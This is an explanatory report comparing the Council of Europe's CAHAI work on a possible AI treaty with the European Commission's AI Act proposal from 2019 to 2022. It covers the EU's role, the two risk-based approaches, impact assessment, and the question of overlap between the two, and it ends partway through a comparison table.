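# The Council of Europe's CAHAI and the European Union's AI Act process, 2019–2022

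## What were the two processes, and how did the EU take part in CAHAI?

Between 2019 and 2021, two European organisations worked on rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Europe ran the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which studied whether states should conclude a treaty on AI and what it might contain. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), wrote a policy paper and then a draft law, the AI Act proposal. More than half of the states in CAHAI also belonged to the EU, and EU officials attended its meetings without a vote.

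### Two organisations, two kinds of law

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is separate from the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. In mid-2020 it had 47 member states with some 830 million citizens, according to its *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). Its members included Russia, Turkey, Ukraine, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Russia's departure in March 2022 reduced the membership to 46. The Committee of Ministers, where each member state has a seat, makes the organisation's decisions.

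After the United Kingdom left at the end of January 2020, the EU had 27 member states, all of which also belonged to the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe is easily confused with the Council of the EU, where ministers from the EU's member states decide on EU laws together with the European Parliament. The European Commission drafts and proposes those laws.

The two organisations also make different kinds of law. A Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and each of them must then implement it domestically, but it can reach well beyond Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) on the July 2020 plenary, Jörg Polakiewicz, the organisation's director of legal advice, told CAHAI that non-member states may join its conventions, whereas its recommendations address only member states. By June 2020, for example, all 47 members and six non-member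 states, including Mexico and Senegal, had ratified Convention 108, its data protection treaty. An EU regulation needs no ratification. Once adopted, it applies directly in all 27 member states, and courts and companies there must follow it as they would a national law.

### The two tracks, 2019–2021

CAHAI started first. The Committee of Ministers approved its mandate five months before the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out policy options. *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the think tank cep, dates the Commission's paper to 19 February 2020. After the Commission's paper, steps in the two processes alternated.

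| Date | Council of Europe | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2019 | Committee of Ministers approves CAHAI's mandate | |
| 18–20 November 2019 | First CAHAI plenary, in Strasbourg | |
| 19 February 2020 | | Commission publishes the White Paper |
| 19 June 2020 | Secretariat replies to the Commission's consultation on the White Paper | |
| 6–8 July 2020 | Second plenary, online | Commission presents the White Paper to CAHAI |
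| 17 December 2020 | CAHAI adopts its feasibility study at the third plenary | |
| 26 February 2021 | Fourth plenary | |
| 21 April 2021 | | Commission publishes the AI Act proposal |
| 5–7 July 2021 | Fifth plenary | Commission and Fundamental Rights Agency present their work to CAHAI |
| 30 November–2 December 2021 | Sixth and last plenary; CAHAI adopts the Possible Elements | |

The feasibility study examined whether a legal framework for AI was needed and possible. The Possible Elements, CAHAI's final document, listed what a treaty and its accompanying instruments could contain. CAHAI finished the study four months before the Commission published its draft law. It then had seven months to consider that draft before finishing the Possible Elements.

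The pandemic delayed CAHAI's second plenary. It was scheduled for Strasbourg in March 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Plenary Meetings* page, but took place by videoconference in July.

### How CAHAI worked

CAHAI's main task was to examine, after broad consultation, the feasibility and potential elements of a legal framework for AI based on the Council of Europe's standards. Its terms of reference, reprinted in full in the Council of Europe's overview of its work on AI (2020), ran until 31 December 2021 and covered only study and preparation, so CAHAI never negotiated a treaty text. They also required the committee to take into account the ongoing work of other international and regional organisations. At the first plenary, delegations asked for co-ordination with the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in particular, to avoid duplication,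 according to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019).

The plenary made the decisions. Each government could send one or more representatives with expertise in digital governance, but each state had a single vote. A small Bureau prepared the meetings. The budget provided for about one and a half secretariat posts and five plenaries over three years, but CAHAI held six.

Three working groups did much of the drafting, and the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page lists their meetings. The Policy Development Group first met in September 2020 and had a draft of the feasibility study by November. In 2021 it turned to a model for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to a paper on AI in the public sector. The Legal Frameworks Group began only in February 2021. It dealt with the questions a treaty would have to settle, such as its scope,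 the classification of risks and whether to include civil liability. The Consultations and Outreach Group handled the public consultation.

Many participants could speak but not vote. Six observer states took part: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. So did companies such as Microsoft and IBM, and civil society organisations such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. More than 200 people attended the third plenary online, according to *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (Council of Europe, 2020). American involvement seems to have been uneven. In July 2020 the United States spoke about the benefits of AI and the danger of stifling innovation, and in February 2021 it sent its deputy permanent observer, but the participant list for July 2021 has no names under the United States.

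Participants without a vote, including the EU, could still influence CAHAI's work through comments. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the December 2020 plenary lists whose comments led to changes in the feasibility study's chapter on the main elements of a legal framework. Two non-voting organisations are on the list, the International Bar Association and AlgorithmWatch, which had commented on the responsibility of public authorities.

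### The EU's seat at the table

Under CAHAI's terms of reference, the EU could send a representative "without the right to vote" and at its own expense. This included, "as appropriate", the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), which researches and advises on fundamental rights but does not make law. The terms listed the EU in the same group as the observer states and organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO.

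The Council of Europe described the EU's status inconsistently. Formally the EU was a "participant", a category distinct from "observer". Yet the secretariat's submission of June 2020 described the EU as contributing "in an observer capacity", and the Council of Europe's announcement *Second plenary meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2020) listed it among "other international organisations". The label made no difference to voting. The EU's formal position did not change when the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* again lists the EU among the participants without a vote.

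EU officials took part in CAHAI from its first plenary. The agenda listed a presentation by Gabriele Mazzini, a legal and policy officer in the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), on the binding international rules that already applied to AI. The Commission, the FRA and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, also reported on their work, and CAHAI welcomed their readiness to contribute.

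At the second plenary, in July 2020, the Commission's representative presented the White Paper and said the Commission was reviewing the responses to its consultation and would spend the following months identifying high-risk applications and defining the obligations of those who operate AI. The representative added that the Commission was "attentive" to CAHAI's work, which did not commit it to anything. Still, CAHAI's members learned the direction of the EU's draft about nine months before they could read it.

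The FRA was more involved in the substance of CAHAI's work. In July 2020 it described its field research on how public bodies and companies in some EU states were using AI. By December it had published the results, and it used them in the debate on the feasibility study. It told CAHAI that the research confirmed gaps in the existing rules, which made them hard for AI operators to interpret and apply. The FRA called for safeguards in law and thought that guidelines, together with a human rights impact assessment, could help. An EU agency was in effect arguing for the kind of framework that CAHAI was considering, while some EU governments in the same meeting were urging caution.

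There are two detailed participant lists for 2021, one in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) on the February plenary and the other in its *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) on the July plenary.

| EU body | 26 February 2021 | 5–7 July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Delegation to the Council of Europe | Per Ibold, minister counsellor; one trainee | One trainee |
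| European Commission | Kilian McDonagh-Dit, administrative assistant, justice department | Yordanka Ivanova, legal and policy officer, digital department |
| Fundamental Rights Agency | Jana Gajdosova, programme manager | Jana Gajdosova; David Reichel, project manager |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Xabier Lareo, technology and security officer; Mario Guglielmetti | Xabier Lareo; Plamen Angelov, legal officer; one trainee |

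These were mostly working-level officials. The EU followed CAHAI steadily, but on this evidence it did not think the plenaries called for senior officials.

### The July 2021 plenary

The fifth plenary matters most for the relation between the two processes, since it was the first after the AI Act proposal, published eleven weeks earlier. The Commission had half an hour on the morning of 6 July, under the heading of co-operation with other international organisations. The FRA spoke in the afternoon, before UNESCO, the office of the UN technology envoy and the OECD. Ivanova presumably gave the Commission's presentation, as she was the only person on the list from a Commission department in Brussels.

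What she told the committee is unknown. The Council of Europe's report covers the whole item in one paragraph, in which CAHAI thanks the speakers and underlines the importance of "continued co-ordination and complementarity". CAHAI had closed the same agenda item with almost the same words a year earlier. The report shows that the exchange took place, but not whether delegates asked about the draft law or whether the Commission asked CAHAI to keep its own text in line with the draft.

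Two announcements at the end of the meeting show how much the people involved in the two processes overlapped. The chair, a Slovenian, told members about a conference on AI regulation and fundamental rights on 20 July, under Slovenia's EU presidency. Hungary's member announced an online event in October on how national and international initiatives on AI regulation could complement each other.

### Members from EU states

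The EU itself had a seat on CAHAI but no vote, while 27 of the committee's 47 voting members were EU states. They also held most of the offices. At its first meeting the committee elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair and Peggy Valcke of Belgium as vice-chair. The other five members of the Bureau came from Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, so only the Swiss member was from outside the EU. The committee's page later listed a Romanian and a British member on the Bureau as well.

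In 2021 the two groups that worked on the content had four co-chairs, all from EU states. Valcke and Riccardo Villa of Italy led the Legal Frameworks Group, and Wolfgang Teves of Germany and Zoltán Turbék of Hungary led the Policy Development Group. All four presented the Possible Elements at the last plenary, according to that meeting's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (Council of Europe, 2021). The consultation group, by contrast, had a co-chair from outside the EU, Andrey Neznamov of Russia, who worked on AI regulation at the bank Sberbank.

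These people all represented their governments, not the Union. Strojin advised the president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, Teves headed a division in the German justice ministry, Villa and Turbék worked in their countries' foreign ministries, and Valcke was a law professor in Leuven. It seems likely that some of them knew the Commission's plans well and that this knowledge influenced the drafting, but they would not have been acting on instructions from Brussels.

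The majority held by the EU's 27 member states is also easy to overrate. CAHAI adopted its most important text, the Possible Elements, unanimously, so nobody had to be outvoted. Some procedural decisions required consensus, which meant a single state could block them. In July 2020, for example, Russia asked the plenary to let further member states attend the next Bureau meeting, and an objection from the Czech Republic was enough to stop it.

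That episode bears on whether the EU states agreed on positions among themselves before they spoke. There is no clear sign that they did before 2022. Germany and Spain favoured Russia's related proposal to enlarge the Bureau permanently, while the Czech Republic preferred to keep the existing size. The differences over substance in December 2020 were more serious. The Netherlands and Sweden wanted the feasibility study's conclusion to favour no particular instrument, and they found its analysis of legal gaps too thin. Germany held that legal certainty called for a new instrument specific to AI. The Netherlands also argued, on its own behalf, that disinformation was a matter for the EU.

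This is weak evidence that EU member states did not coordinate. The reports on the 2021 plenaries rarely name the delegation behind a remark, and ministries could have discussed their positions in Brussels without a Strasbourg meeting report recording it. But open disagreement of this kind makes a common EU line unlikely, at least in 2020. The EU did have a formal way to negotiate as a bloc in Strasbourg. Another Council of Europe committee noted that on 6 June 2019 the Council of the EU had authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU on a new protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Those were treaty negotiations, however, and CAHAI had no treaty text to negotiate.

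## How far did the two risk-based approaches agree?

CAHAI and the Commission agreed that legal duties should grow with the risk an AI system poses, and they worried about many of the same uses. They disagreed mainly about how to identify risky systems. The Commission wanted to list risky uses in the law, whereas CAHAI wanted each system assessed in the setting where it would operate. CAHAI also wanted to give rights to people affected by AI, which the Commission's draft mostly left to other laws.

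### The White Paper and the feasibility study

In the White Paper of February 2020, the Commission suggested that an AI application should count as high-risk only if it met two conditions. It had to operate in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use also had to be likely to create such risks. Software for scheduling hospital appointments would not normally count as high-risk, even though healthcare is a risky sector. The Commission considered a few uses high-risk in any sector: recruitment, other uses affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features).

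*A European strategy on AI* (Scalzo, 2021), a presentation by a Commission official, summarised the duties that could follow. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. They would also need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. Makers of other systems could join a voluntary labelling scheme. The White Paper proposed no bans. The Commission received 1,215 responses to its consultation. Respondents were divided on limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, with 43% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

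Ten months later, in paragraphs 42 to 44 of the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI recommended a risk-based approach "targeting the specific application context". A footnote describes this as in line with the White Paper, but the two approaches agreed only in a general sense. The Commission would have settled in advance which sectors were risky. CAHAI stressed that the same technology can do good in one context and harm in another, so it called for regular assessments of the risks in each context. It also thought it relevant whether using AI was riskier than not using it.

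The committee added precaution, which the White Paper's test did not include. It said states should consider prohibitions where, for example, an AI system posed a significant risk and it was very uncertain whether the harm could be reversed. If the risk was significant or unknown and existing law offered no adequate way to reduce it, states should consider further restrictions or, "where essential", a ban or moratorium. CAHAI called these red lines and gave as possible examples the covert manipulation of individuals, and remote biometric recognition and other tracking that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring. It would still have allowed exceptional uses under strict legal conditions.

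Part of the case for red lines was commercial. CAHAI thought an international agreement would address the objection that a state puts its companies at a disadvantage if it bans a use of AI on its own.

### The AI Act proposal

The Commission dropped the two-part test in April 2021. Article 1 of its AI Act proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (European Commission, 2021), lists prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules. Sioli (2021) arranged these in four tiers in *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Commission presentation to EU governments.

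| Tier | Examples | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Prohibition |
| High risk | Recruitment, medical devices | Requirements and a conformity assessment before sale or use |
| Specific transparency duties | Chatbots, deep fakes, emotion recognition | Notice to the people concerned, or a label |
| Minimal or no risk | Biometric authentication | No compulsory duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

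The tiers could overlap, so a high-risk system might also have transparency duties.

Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices. Two concerned manipulation: subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability, where either was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The other two were social scoring by public authorities and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The ban on police use had wide exceptions. Sioli explained that officers could still use the technology to search for victims of crime, respond to threats to life or terrorism, and pursue serious crime, if a court or independent authority approved it beforehand. Other remote biometric identification remained legal but was classed as high-risk.

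The high-risk tier covered AI safety components in products, such as machinery, for which EU law already required an outside assessment. It also covered a list of uses in eight fields, among them education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to public benefits. The Commission could later add uses within those fields. Most duties fell on the "provider", who develops the system or has it developed, and fewer on the "user", the organisation that operates it. This is how EU product safety law usually works, and Scalzo, in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, described the proposal as "classic" internal market rules.

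### The Possible Elements and HUDERIA

CAHAI's final scheme is in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), which the committee had adopted in December 2021. CAHAI recommended that a treaty set up a method for sorting AI systems into categories, for example "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk". Every system would go through an initial review. If that gave clear and objective signs of risk, a full Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA) would follow, and its result could change the system's category. The assessment had four main steps:

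1. Identify the relevant risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
2. Assess the impact, taking into account how likely and how severe the effects are.
3. Examine who is responsible for reducing the impact, and what role the affected people and other stakeholders have.
4. Choose measures to reduce the risks, and keep evaluating them.

In the second step, assessors could look at the system's purpose and autonomy, the quality of its data, the number of people it reaches, whether they are vulnerable, and whether the harm is reversible. They would not yet weigh benefits against harms; whether a legitimate interest justified using the system anyway was a question for a later stage. CAHAI admitted that effects on democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess than effects on human rights, where the obligations are clearer. It suggested using effects on human rights as an indication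 of the other two. For instance, a system that hampers free elections also hampers democracy.

The duty to assess impact was to be part of the legal framework, but the HUDERIA model was non-binding and did not have to appear in a treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on the Policy Development Group's October meeting, some delegations wanted to let each state define the elements of the assessment, but the majority disagreed. The group also discussed a 355-page version of the model by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, but only took note of it.

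In 2020 CAHAI wanted to exempt risk-free applications from any additional rules. According to the Council of Europe's record, several members of CAHAI's Legal Frameworks Group argued in September 2021 that applications can be low-risk but never risk-free, and the group agreed on minimum safeguards for all of them. This moved CAHAI away from the Commission, which left minimal-risk systems without compulsory duties.

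### Comparing the two texts of 2021

| | AI Act proposal | Possible Elements |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Who classifies, and how | EU lawmakers, by listing products and uses | Reviewers of each system, using common criteria |
| Bans | Four practices, one with wide exceptions | Possible for unacceptable risks, as a last resort and reversible |
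| Rights and remedies | Notice in some cases; no new right to challenge a decision | Notice, human review and an effective remedy, with exceptions |
| Research | Rules apply mainly once a system is on the market or in use | Free in principle, but states could consider bans |
| Defence | Excludes exclusively military AI | Excludes national defence; leaves "dual use" and national security open |

The first row exaggerates the difference. Fundamental rights in EU law overlap heavily with those in the European Convention on Human Rights, so both texts would cover a discriminatory hiring system. The Commission still started from the market. The first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gives the purpose as improving the internal market and includes a high level of protection for health, safety and rights among the public interests pursued. CAHAI clearly covered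 more on democracy. It wanted a treaty to consider how AI and large online platforms shape public opinion. The Commission's high-risk list had a field for "democratic processes", but the only use listed there was assisting judges.

The Commission's list gives more certainty about classification. A company can usually tell from it whether its system is covered, but a harmful use that nobody foresaw is not covered until someone amends the list. CAHAI's method could catch such a use, but it depends on whoever does the initial review, and CAHAI did not specify who that would be. A maker or city doing the review itself would have some reason to find few signs of risk if it preferred to avoid a full assessment.

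The two organisations also used "unacceptable risk" differently. In the Commission's scheme the label meant prohibition, whereas CAHAI's scheme allowed a ban only if no other feasible and equally effective measure could reduce the risk. States would also need a procedure for lifting a ban once the risk had fallen.

Social scoring is the clearest case of similar wording with different coverage. The Commission proposed to ban public authorities, or anyone acting for them, from rating people's trustworthiness over time based on their behaviour or personality, if the score led to unfavourable treatment that was in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. CAHAI was concerned with scoring "to determine access to essential services", whoever did it. A private electricity supplier that refused customers because of a social score would fall outside the Commission's ban but within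 CAHAI's concern. If a city used such a score to keep people out of a sports club, only the Commission's ban might apply. CAHAI also did not propose a ban and wrote only that these systems "may require particular attention". Its members had disagreed about this. According to the Council of Europe, some delegations argued in the spring of 2021 that social scoring might have benefits and that a risk assessment should weigh them.

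CAHAI also struggled with research. *Progress Report* (Valcke and Villa, 2021) describes a proposal by the secretariat, inspired by the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, to require ethics reviews before AI research began. The July plenary produced no clear majority on how to treat research. CAHAI eventually recommended that research be free, within the limits of safety and human rights, but that states consider banning the development of systems with unacceptable risks. The Commission's proposal had less to do with research because it dealt mainly with systems on the market or in use.

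The defence exclusions had different origins. The Council of Europe's Statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, so CAHAI had to exclude it. It was less clear whether to exclude "dual-use" systems, which have both military and civilian purposes. The Council of Europe reported that some delegations wanted to leave them out because military and civilian uses are hard to separate, while others feared that developers would use the exclusion to avoid the treaty. The Commission excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes, so its rules would presumably still have covered dual-use systems.

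### One benefits system under both texts

Suppose both texts were in force as written and a city bought an AI system that decides who is eligible for a housing allowance. The Commission's proposal would bind the system's maker and the city directly, while CAHAI's elements would apply to them through national law.

Under the AI Act proposal, the system would be easy to classify, since the high-risk list included systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The maker would have to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and test its accuracy. For this kind of system, the maker could carry out the conformity assessment itself. It would then affix the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity. It would also have to enter the system in an EU database and monitor it after the sale. The city would have fewer duties. It would have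 to follow the instructions, ensure human oversight, watch for risks and report serious incidents. If the city had built the system itself, it would have the maker's duties too.

A rejected applicant would gain little directly. The proposal gave her no right to learn that AI had decided her case, to demand a human review or to complain to the supervisory authority. She would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions or her country's procedure for appealing a city's decision. She might still benefit indirectly, because better data and oversight should prevent some wrong refusals.

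Under the Possible Elements, someone would first review the system and very probably call for a full HUDERIA. The feasibility study had named welfare decisions as a threat to the right to social security. Assessors might find that the system wrongly refuses people with irregular incomes. They would then estimate how many applicants this affects and whether a later payment could undo the harm, since a family may have lost its home by then. They would also establish who was responsible for correcting errors, whether the maker, the city or the caseworkers. Finally, they might require a caseworker to check every refusal, and monitor whether these checks helped.

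The city would have to provide for human review and explain what part the system played in a decision. CAHAI also suggested public registers of AI in the public sector, which would show each system's purpose and the result of its HUDERIA. The maker's duties are less clear than under the EU proposal. CAHAI called for data governance, safety and transparency but did not divide these duties between maker and user. But a company acting for the city would have to meet the same standards as the city.

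The applicant would be much better off because she could claim information about the use of AI, a human review and an effective remedy before a national authority, although the law could allow legitimate exceptions. These rights would come from general rules on public administration. CAHAI thought a general treaty should not regulate social benefits in detail and left that to possible later instruments.

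Suppose a second city buys the same product but has half as many caseworkers. The maker's conformity assessment would normally cover both sales. But CAHAI wanted a reassessment when a system moves to a new context, and in the second city the check by caseworkers might no longer be realistic. If either city began to rate applicants' trustworthiness from unpaid parking fines or social media posts, it would probably break the Commission's ban on social scoring, and it would at least risk a ban under CAHAI's scheme.

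### Who influenced whom?

The dates allow for influence in both directions. CAHAI's feasibility study named possible red lines four months before the Commission proposed its bans. The two lists match closely, with manipulation, social scoring and remote biometric recognition in both. The White Paper proposed no bans, and Scalzo's presentation of 25 March 2021, four weeks before the Commission's proposal, mentioned none. So the feasibility study could have influenced the Commission.

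A common source is at least as plausible. The Commission's expert group on AI had flagged citizen scoring, covert AI systems and the tracking of individuals in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated that group, later worked for CAHAI as an independent expert. The feasibility study has a footnote citing an article she wrote with Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the expert group's chair, where it discusses the value of an international agreement on red lines. On that point, CAHAI drew on work by people around the Commission.

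For the three risk labels, the Commission came first, publishing its tiers in April 2021. In June, Valcke and Villa named only "low risk" and "high risk" as the minimum categories. CAHAI's working groups spoke of low, medium and high risk in September and October. According to the Council of Europe, the Legal Frameworks Group "discussed and amended" the examples of categories in early November. The text adopted in December had "unacceptable" in place of "medium". This brought CAHAI closer to the Commission's wording, but the report does not give a reason for the change. CAHAI also had other models, such as the German proposal mentioned in the White Paper for five levels of risk, from no regulation to a complete ban.

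The meeting records show that CAHAI's drafters knew the Commission's text. On 27 May 2021 Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, told the Policy Development Group that the secretariat had analysed it and found "a convergence of approach on important substantive issues", according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on that meeting. An official from the Commission's justice department took part in the Legal Frameworks Group. CAHAI also recommended definitions compatible with those in other AI instruments. None of this shows that a particular phrase came from the Commission. For example, both 2021 texts include regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, but CAHAI had already mentioned them in the feasibility study.

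The clearest trace of EU-style regulation in CAHAI's work is a reference in the September draft to "conformity assessments", a standard tool of EU product law. The Legal Frameworks Group deleted it because such assessments fell outside the Council of Europe's remit. The drafters evidently considered the EU's methods and did not simply copy them. It seems likely that the label "unacceptable risk" came from the Commission's proposal, and rather less likely that the Commission took its bans from CAHAI. The drafts that might settle the question are not public. The Council of Europe reported that CAHAI decided at its last plenary to pass its working groups' material on to the CAI but to keep it from the general public.

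## Did the two processes duplicate each other?

The two processes dealt with many of the same issues, but the 2021 texts duplicated each other less than critics feared. An EU state bound by both would probably have had to require overlapping assessments of the same AI system. It might also have been unable to ban a use of AI that the treaty treated as unacceptable, because EU market law allowed that use. Most of the other overlaps were easy to reconcile.

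### Who worried about overlap

From CAHAI's first meeting in 2019, delegations asked it to avoid duplicating the EU's work. The concern became more concrete in April 2021, when the Commission published the AI Act proposal. If the proposal became law, an EU state that also ratified a Council of Europe treaty could face two definitions of AI, two risk assessments for one system, and conflicting duties.

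CAHAI was consulting governments, companies and other organisations at the time. The consultation ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021 and drew 260 replies, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). Civil society sent 31% of them, public authorities 28%, academia 20% and business 19%. CAHAI had approved the questionnaire in February, so no question dealt with the Commission's draft. Anyone who replied in the first three weeks could not have read the draft. The Commission sent a letter describing its proposal. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021) also lists a reply from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

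Respondents raised the issue anyway, mostly as a concern about "fragmentation". Some complained that there were too many instruments, most of them non-binding, which left states so much room for interpretation that the EU's internal market could fragment. Respondents from all sectors asked European and international organisations to co-operate. Others said a convention should take account of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), its planned law on digital services and the Commission's rules on AI. The secretariat wrote that respondents had "often asserted" the risk of fragmentation, but it did not count how many had done so.

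Fragmentation was also an argument for a treaty. The respondents who worried about the internal market wanted a common legal framework that would bring the European and international initiatives together. More respondents seem to have worried about gaps in the law than about having too much of it. Only about a tenth thought existing instruments were sufficient. Among those who disagreed, 137 said existing law failed to protect people effectively against the risks of AI, while only 70 said there were too many instruments and that they were hard to apply to AI. However, these answers concerned existing law and do not show what respondents thought of a treaty alongside the AI Act proposal.

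Among governments, France came closest to raising the specific worry about duplication. Its reply, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (F to M)* (2021), is dated 18 May, almost four weeks after the Commission published its draft. French officials thought the draft would fill some of the gaps left by the GDPR. Asked about other issues, they raised the question of how CAHAI's framework would fit with other instruments under study, but did not elaborate. They also wanted the future European legislation to respect the division of powers in the treaties and the states' own responsibility for national security. Malta's education ministry, replying six days after the draft was published, named it as an effective instrument but also complained that there were too many instruments.

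### The case for complementarity

The simplest argument for a treaty was that it could bind governments that the AI Act would not. In 2021, 20 of the Council of Europe's 47 members were outside the EU. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, argued in its reply to the consultation that facial recognition posed a greater danger in these countries because they lacked equivalent data protection rules. It cited Russia, where the authorities were using the technology to identify and arrest protesters. It thought this made a convention with a higher level of protection more important.

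In paragraph 7 of the Possible Elements, CAHAI recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could join, which would also give companies and researchers working across borders more equal conditions. It pointed out that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 66 parties and Convention 108, the data protection treaty, had 55.

The argument from reach is sound but depends on states ratifying the treaty. During the Legal Frameworks Group's final review of CAHAI's Possible Elements in November 2021, Russia reserved its position on the paragraphs about red lines and supervisory authorities, according to the Council of Europe. It had already told the secretariat that it could not support the chapter on impact assessments. CAHAI still adopted the document a month later, but given these objections, Russia would have been unlikely to ratify a strict treaty. The argument works better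 for states such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which were outside the EU and more likely to join.

A second argument was that the AI Act proposal gave few rights to the people affected by AI. In paragraph 17, CAHAI preferred to combine obligations on states with some "direct, concrete and positive rights" for individuals. In the consultation, 123 respondents criticised existing law for not giving affected people specific rights. The European Youth Forum asked for a right to refuse to be subject to an AI system and for compensation for victims.

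The GDPR already gave people in the EU rights over automated decisions, but CDT Europe considered these insufficient. It argued that the GDPR was poorly enforced and relied on individual consent, which people often give without understanding what they are consenting to. CDT Europe overstated the role of consent, which is only one of several legal grounds for processing data under the GDPR. It argued more convincingly that someone who has suffered discrimination by an algorithm needs to know how the algorithm reached its decision before she can use a remedy.

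Because the treaty was based on human rights, CAHAI could also include matters that the Commission's draft left out. CAHAI proposed public debate about AI and protection for whistle-blowers who report harmful AI systems. The EU already had a general directive on whistle-blowers, so this protection would have mattered more outside the EU.

### The data protection precedent

Both organisations had regulated data protection before. Convention 108 dates from 1981, and the Council of Europe updated it in 2018, two years after the EU adopted the GDPR. According to CAHAI's feasibility study, the updated convention was made consistent with the GDPR. EU states could therefore belong to both systems, and countries outside the EU could join the convention without adopting all of EU law. Respondents to the 2021 consultation named these two instruments as the closest existing models for binding rules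 on AI.

The data protection precedent shows that a treaty and an EU regulation on the same subject can coexist, but consistency was easier to achieve there than it would be for AI. The GDPR and Convention 108 both set principles for handling data and give rights to the people concerned, whereas the AI Act proposal was mainly a product safety law and CAHAI was planning a human rights treaty. Timing does not explain the difference, since most of the updated convention was drafted while the GDPR was itself still a proposal.

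CAHAI wanted the AI treaty's rules on data governance to build on Convention 108 and its amending protocol, and it wanted regulatory sandboxes to comply with both. But in November 2021 some delegations asked for the text to remain open to states that were not party to a particular convention, since too close a link could put off the non-European countries that CAHAI hoped to attract.

### What CAHAI did about overlap

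CAHAI dealt with the issue of duplication partly through its membership. A June 2021 progress report by Teves and Turbék, the co-chairs of the Policy Development Group, lists an official from the Commission's justice department as a participant in the group, which was designing the HUDERIA. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Fundamental Rights Agency also had people there. Someone in the group could therefore have pointed out any serious conflict between the HUDERIA and the Commission's plans.

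The Council of Europe reported that the July plenary told both drafting groups to take the consultation results into account. But the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI* page describes the analysis as a "non-binding support tool".

The Possible Elements contain four passages on consistency or duplication, and only three of them bear on the EU's rules:

- In paragraph 8, CAHAI recommended that the treaty take into account "existing and upcoming" rules of the EU, the UN system and the OECD. "Upcoming" plainly covers the AI Act proposal.
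- In paragraph 13, it recommended that definitions be compatible "in so far as possible" with those in other instruments on AI.
- In paragraph 47, it warned that it would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome" to require impact assessments that diverged from regulatory approaches under domestic law. It did not name the EU, but the warning would presumably cover directly applicable EU regulations too.
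- Paragraph 15 is about existing international law, including human rights law. CAHAI wanted to adapt existing rights for AI only where careful examination showed that they gave too little protection.

In paragraph 15, CAHAI was concerned that a new treaty might repeat or weaken the European Convention on Human Rights and similar instruments. This concern did not depend on the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, but the paragraph is easy to misread because it is the only one of the four that uses the word "duplication".

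The other three paragraphs advise future negotiators without settling which rule should prevail if the treaty and EU law conflict. The minutes of the Legal Frameworks Group's last meeting record discussions of military uses, "unlawful harm" and the term "gender equality", but not of overlap with the AI Act proposal. Perhaps the members thought it was too early to discuss overlap, since neither text was final.

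Governments also discussed co-ordination outside CAHAI. In 2021, EU states hosted three conferences on AI rules. Germany held one in January and Slovenia held one on 20 July, during its EU presidency. Hungary held the third, "Current and Future Challenges of Coordinated Policies on AI Regulation", on 26 October. Germany and Hungary were each chairing the Committee of Ministers at the time. According to the Council of Europe, CAHAI's Bureau learned on 9 November that Hungary would brief the last plenary on its conference. The Bureau was preparing the final discussion of the Possible Elements at the same meeting, but its report records no lessons from the conference for that text. The conferences show that these governments took co-ordination seriously, but they are weak evidence of any effect on CAHAI's work.

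### Which overlaps were real?

Suppose an EU state had been bound by both 2021 texts, with the Possible Elements turned into a treaty.

| Subject | Overlap for an EU state | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Possible; CAHAI had not yet chosen a definition | Avoidable in negotiations |
| National supervision | Both texts called for supervisory authorities | Minor; one authority could do both jobs |
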